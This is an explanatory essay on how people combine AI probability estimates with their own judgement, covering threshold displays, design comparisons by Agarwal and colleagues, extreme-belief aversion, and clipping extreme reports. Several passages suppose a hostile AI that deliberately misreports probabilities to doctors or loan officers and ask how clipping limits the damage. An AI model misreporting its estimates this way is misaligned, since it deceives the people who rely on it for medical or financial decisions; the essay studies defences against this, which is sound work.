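Less information can lead to a better decision. Suppose a loan officer averages the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment with his own hunch, and approves the loan if the result is above 50%. His hunch adds no information to the AI's estimate, as was true of the specialists in the experiment. If the AI's estimate is 60% and his hunch is 35%, the average is 47.5% and he wrongly refuses. If he learns only that the estimate is above 50%, and such estimates average 75%, he uses 75% instead, gets 55%, and approves.

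The same message could make a more sceptical officer do worse. If his hunch is 20%, he refuses when he hears "above 50%", even if the exact score is 95% and hearing it would have persuaded him. So the best threshold depends on the person. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each specialist a personal threshold would raise accuracy by a further 2.5 points, and that about 45% of them would get a different threshold from the common one.

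Specialists who were more willing to rely on the AI gained more from it. Men's accuracy improved almost four times as much as women's, which Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute to men's greater willingness to take the AI's advice. But in the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to override the AI. It would be unwise to generalize about men and women from either result.

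Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer a way to compare such designs without first working out which mistakes people make. The designer measures how often people classify a case correctly after seeing each AI probability. Suppose they are right 68% of the time when they see 60%, 73% when they see 70%, and 76% when they see 80%. If half of the cases have a probability of 60% and half 80%, showing the exact figures gives an accuracy of 72%. Showing 70% for every case, which is true on average, gives 73%. Letting the AI decide the 80% cases alone and showing people the exact figure for the rest gives 74%, the average of 80% and 68%.

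This calculation assumes that people respond to a given figure in the same way whatever the system does with other cases. The approach accurately predicted how well people would do under designs the researchers had not used to fit it. They also found that showing people the AI's predictions had negligible value.

Both methods aim to correct the user's mistakes and assume that the AI's probabilities are honest. But a yes-or-no output would also limit what a hostile AI could do. In the triage example with nine AIs in ten truthful, a doctor who learned only whether the AI's estimate was above 50%, and read the two answers as 70% and 30%, would judge at least 79.0% of patients correctly. Clipping exact reports guarantees 79.7%, and believing them guarantees only 77.5%. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test their thresholds against a hostile AI.

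### Why people avoid near-certainty

People tend to avoid beliefs close to 0% or 100% even when the evidence justifies them, which economists call *extreme-belief aversion*. Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and another holds 30%. Someone picks a bag at random and draws five red chips in a row, putting each one back. The chance that they picked the mostly red bag is 98.6%, but a person with this aversion might estimate it at no more than 90%.

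Dworczak and Smolin suggest that this behaviour could be protective, because clipping a doubtful source's reports has the same effect. If so, a patient who refuses to be 99% sure of anything an app says may be acting sensibly.

The competing explanation is that people make a mistake. In the example with the bags, everyone knows what each bag contains and how the draws work. There is no hostile source to guard against, so a person who stops at 90% and bets accordingly loses money. People may instead distrust the experimenter or follow a habit that serves them well outside the laboratory, but these explanations could account for almost any reluctance to believe evidence. They need support from a prediction that doesn't also follow from ordinary underreaction.

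Clipping predicts that people will take moderate reports at face value and treat all extreme reports alike. Someone who merely underreacts discounts every report, but a stronger one still moves her further. The table compares the limits for a doctor who thinks three AIs in four are truthful with the beliefs of a person who gives a report half its proper weight, which means taking the square root of the odds.

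| AI's report | Belief after clipping at 64% | Belief after underreacting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55% |
| 90% | 64% | 75% |
| 99% | 64% | 91% |

The formula Agarwal and colleagues fitted to the radiologists has the second shape, because it gives the AI the same weight at every level of confidence. But they were not trying to distinguish underreaction from clipping, so their result doesn't rule out clipping. None of the experiments described here tested clipping directly. The students and the language models had a known bias or private preferences, and the radiologists and loan specialists used AIs that could be wrong but were not trying to deceive them.

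The closest evidence is Blanes i Vidal's finding that favorable forecasts from habitually optimistic analysts did not move share prices. However, the investors in that study knew the direction of the analysts' bias.

The radiologists' results also show that clipping could lose useful advice if an AI is merely imperfect. The AI's predictions helped them most when it was confident, and a doctor who clips would discount those predictions.

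A direct test would be to tell people how likely the AI is to be hostile, then vary that probability. If people clip as Dworczak and Smolin recommend, raising the share of truthful AIs in the triage example from three in four to nine in ten should raise the highest report they take at face value from 64% to 76%. If they avoid near-certainty only by mistake, we have no reason to expect their limit to rise this way.
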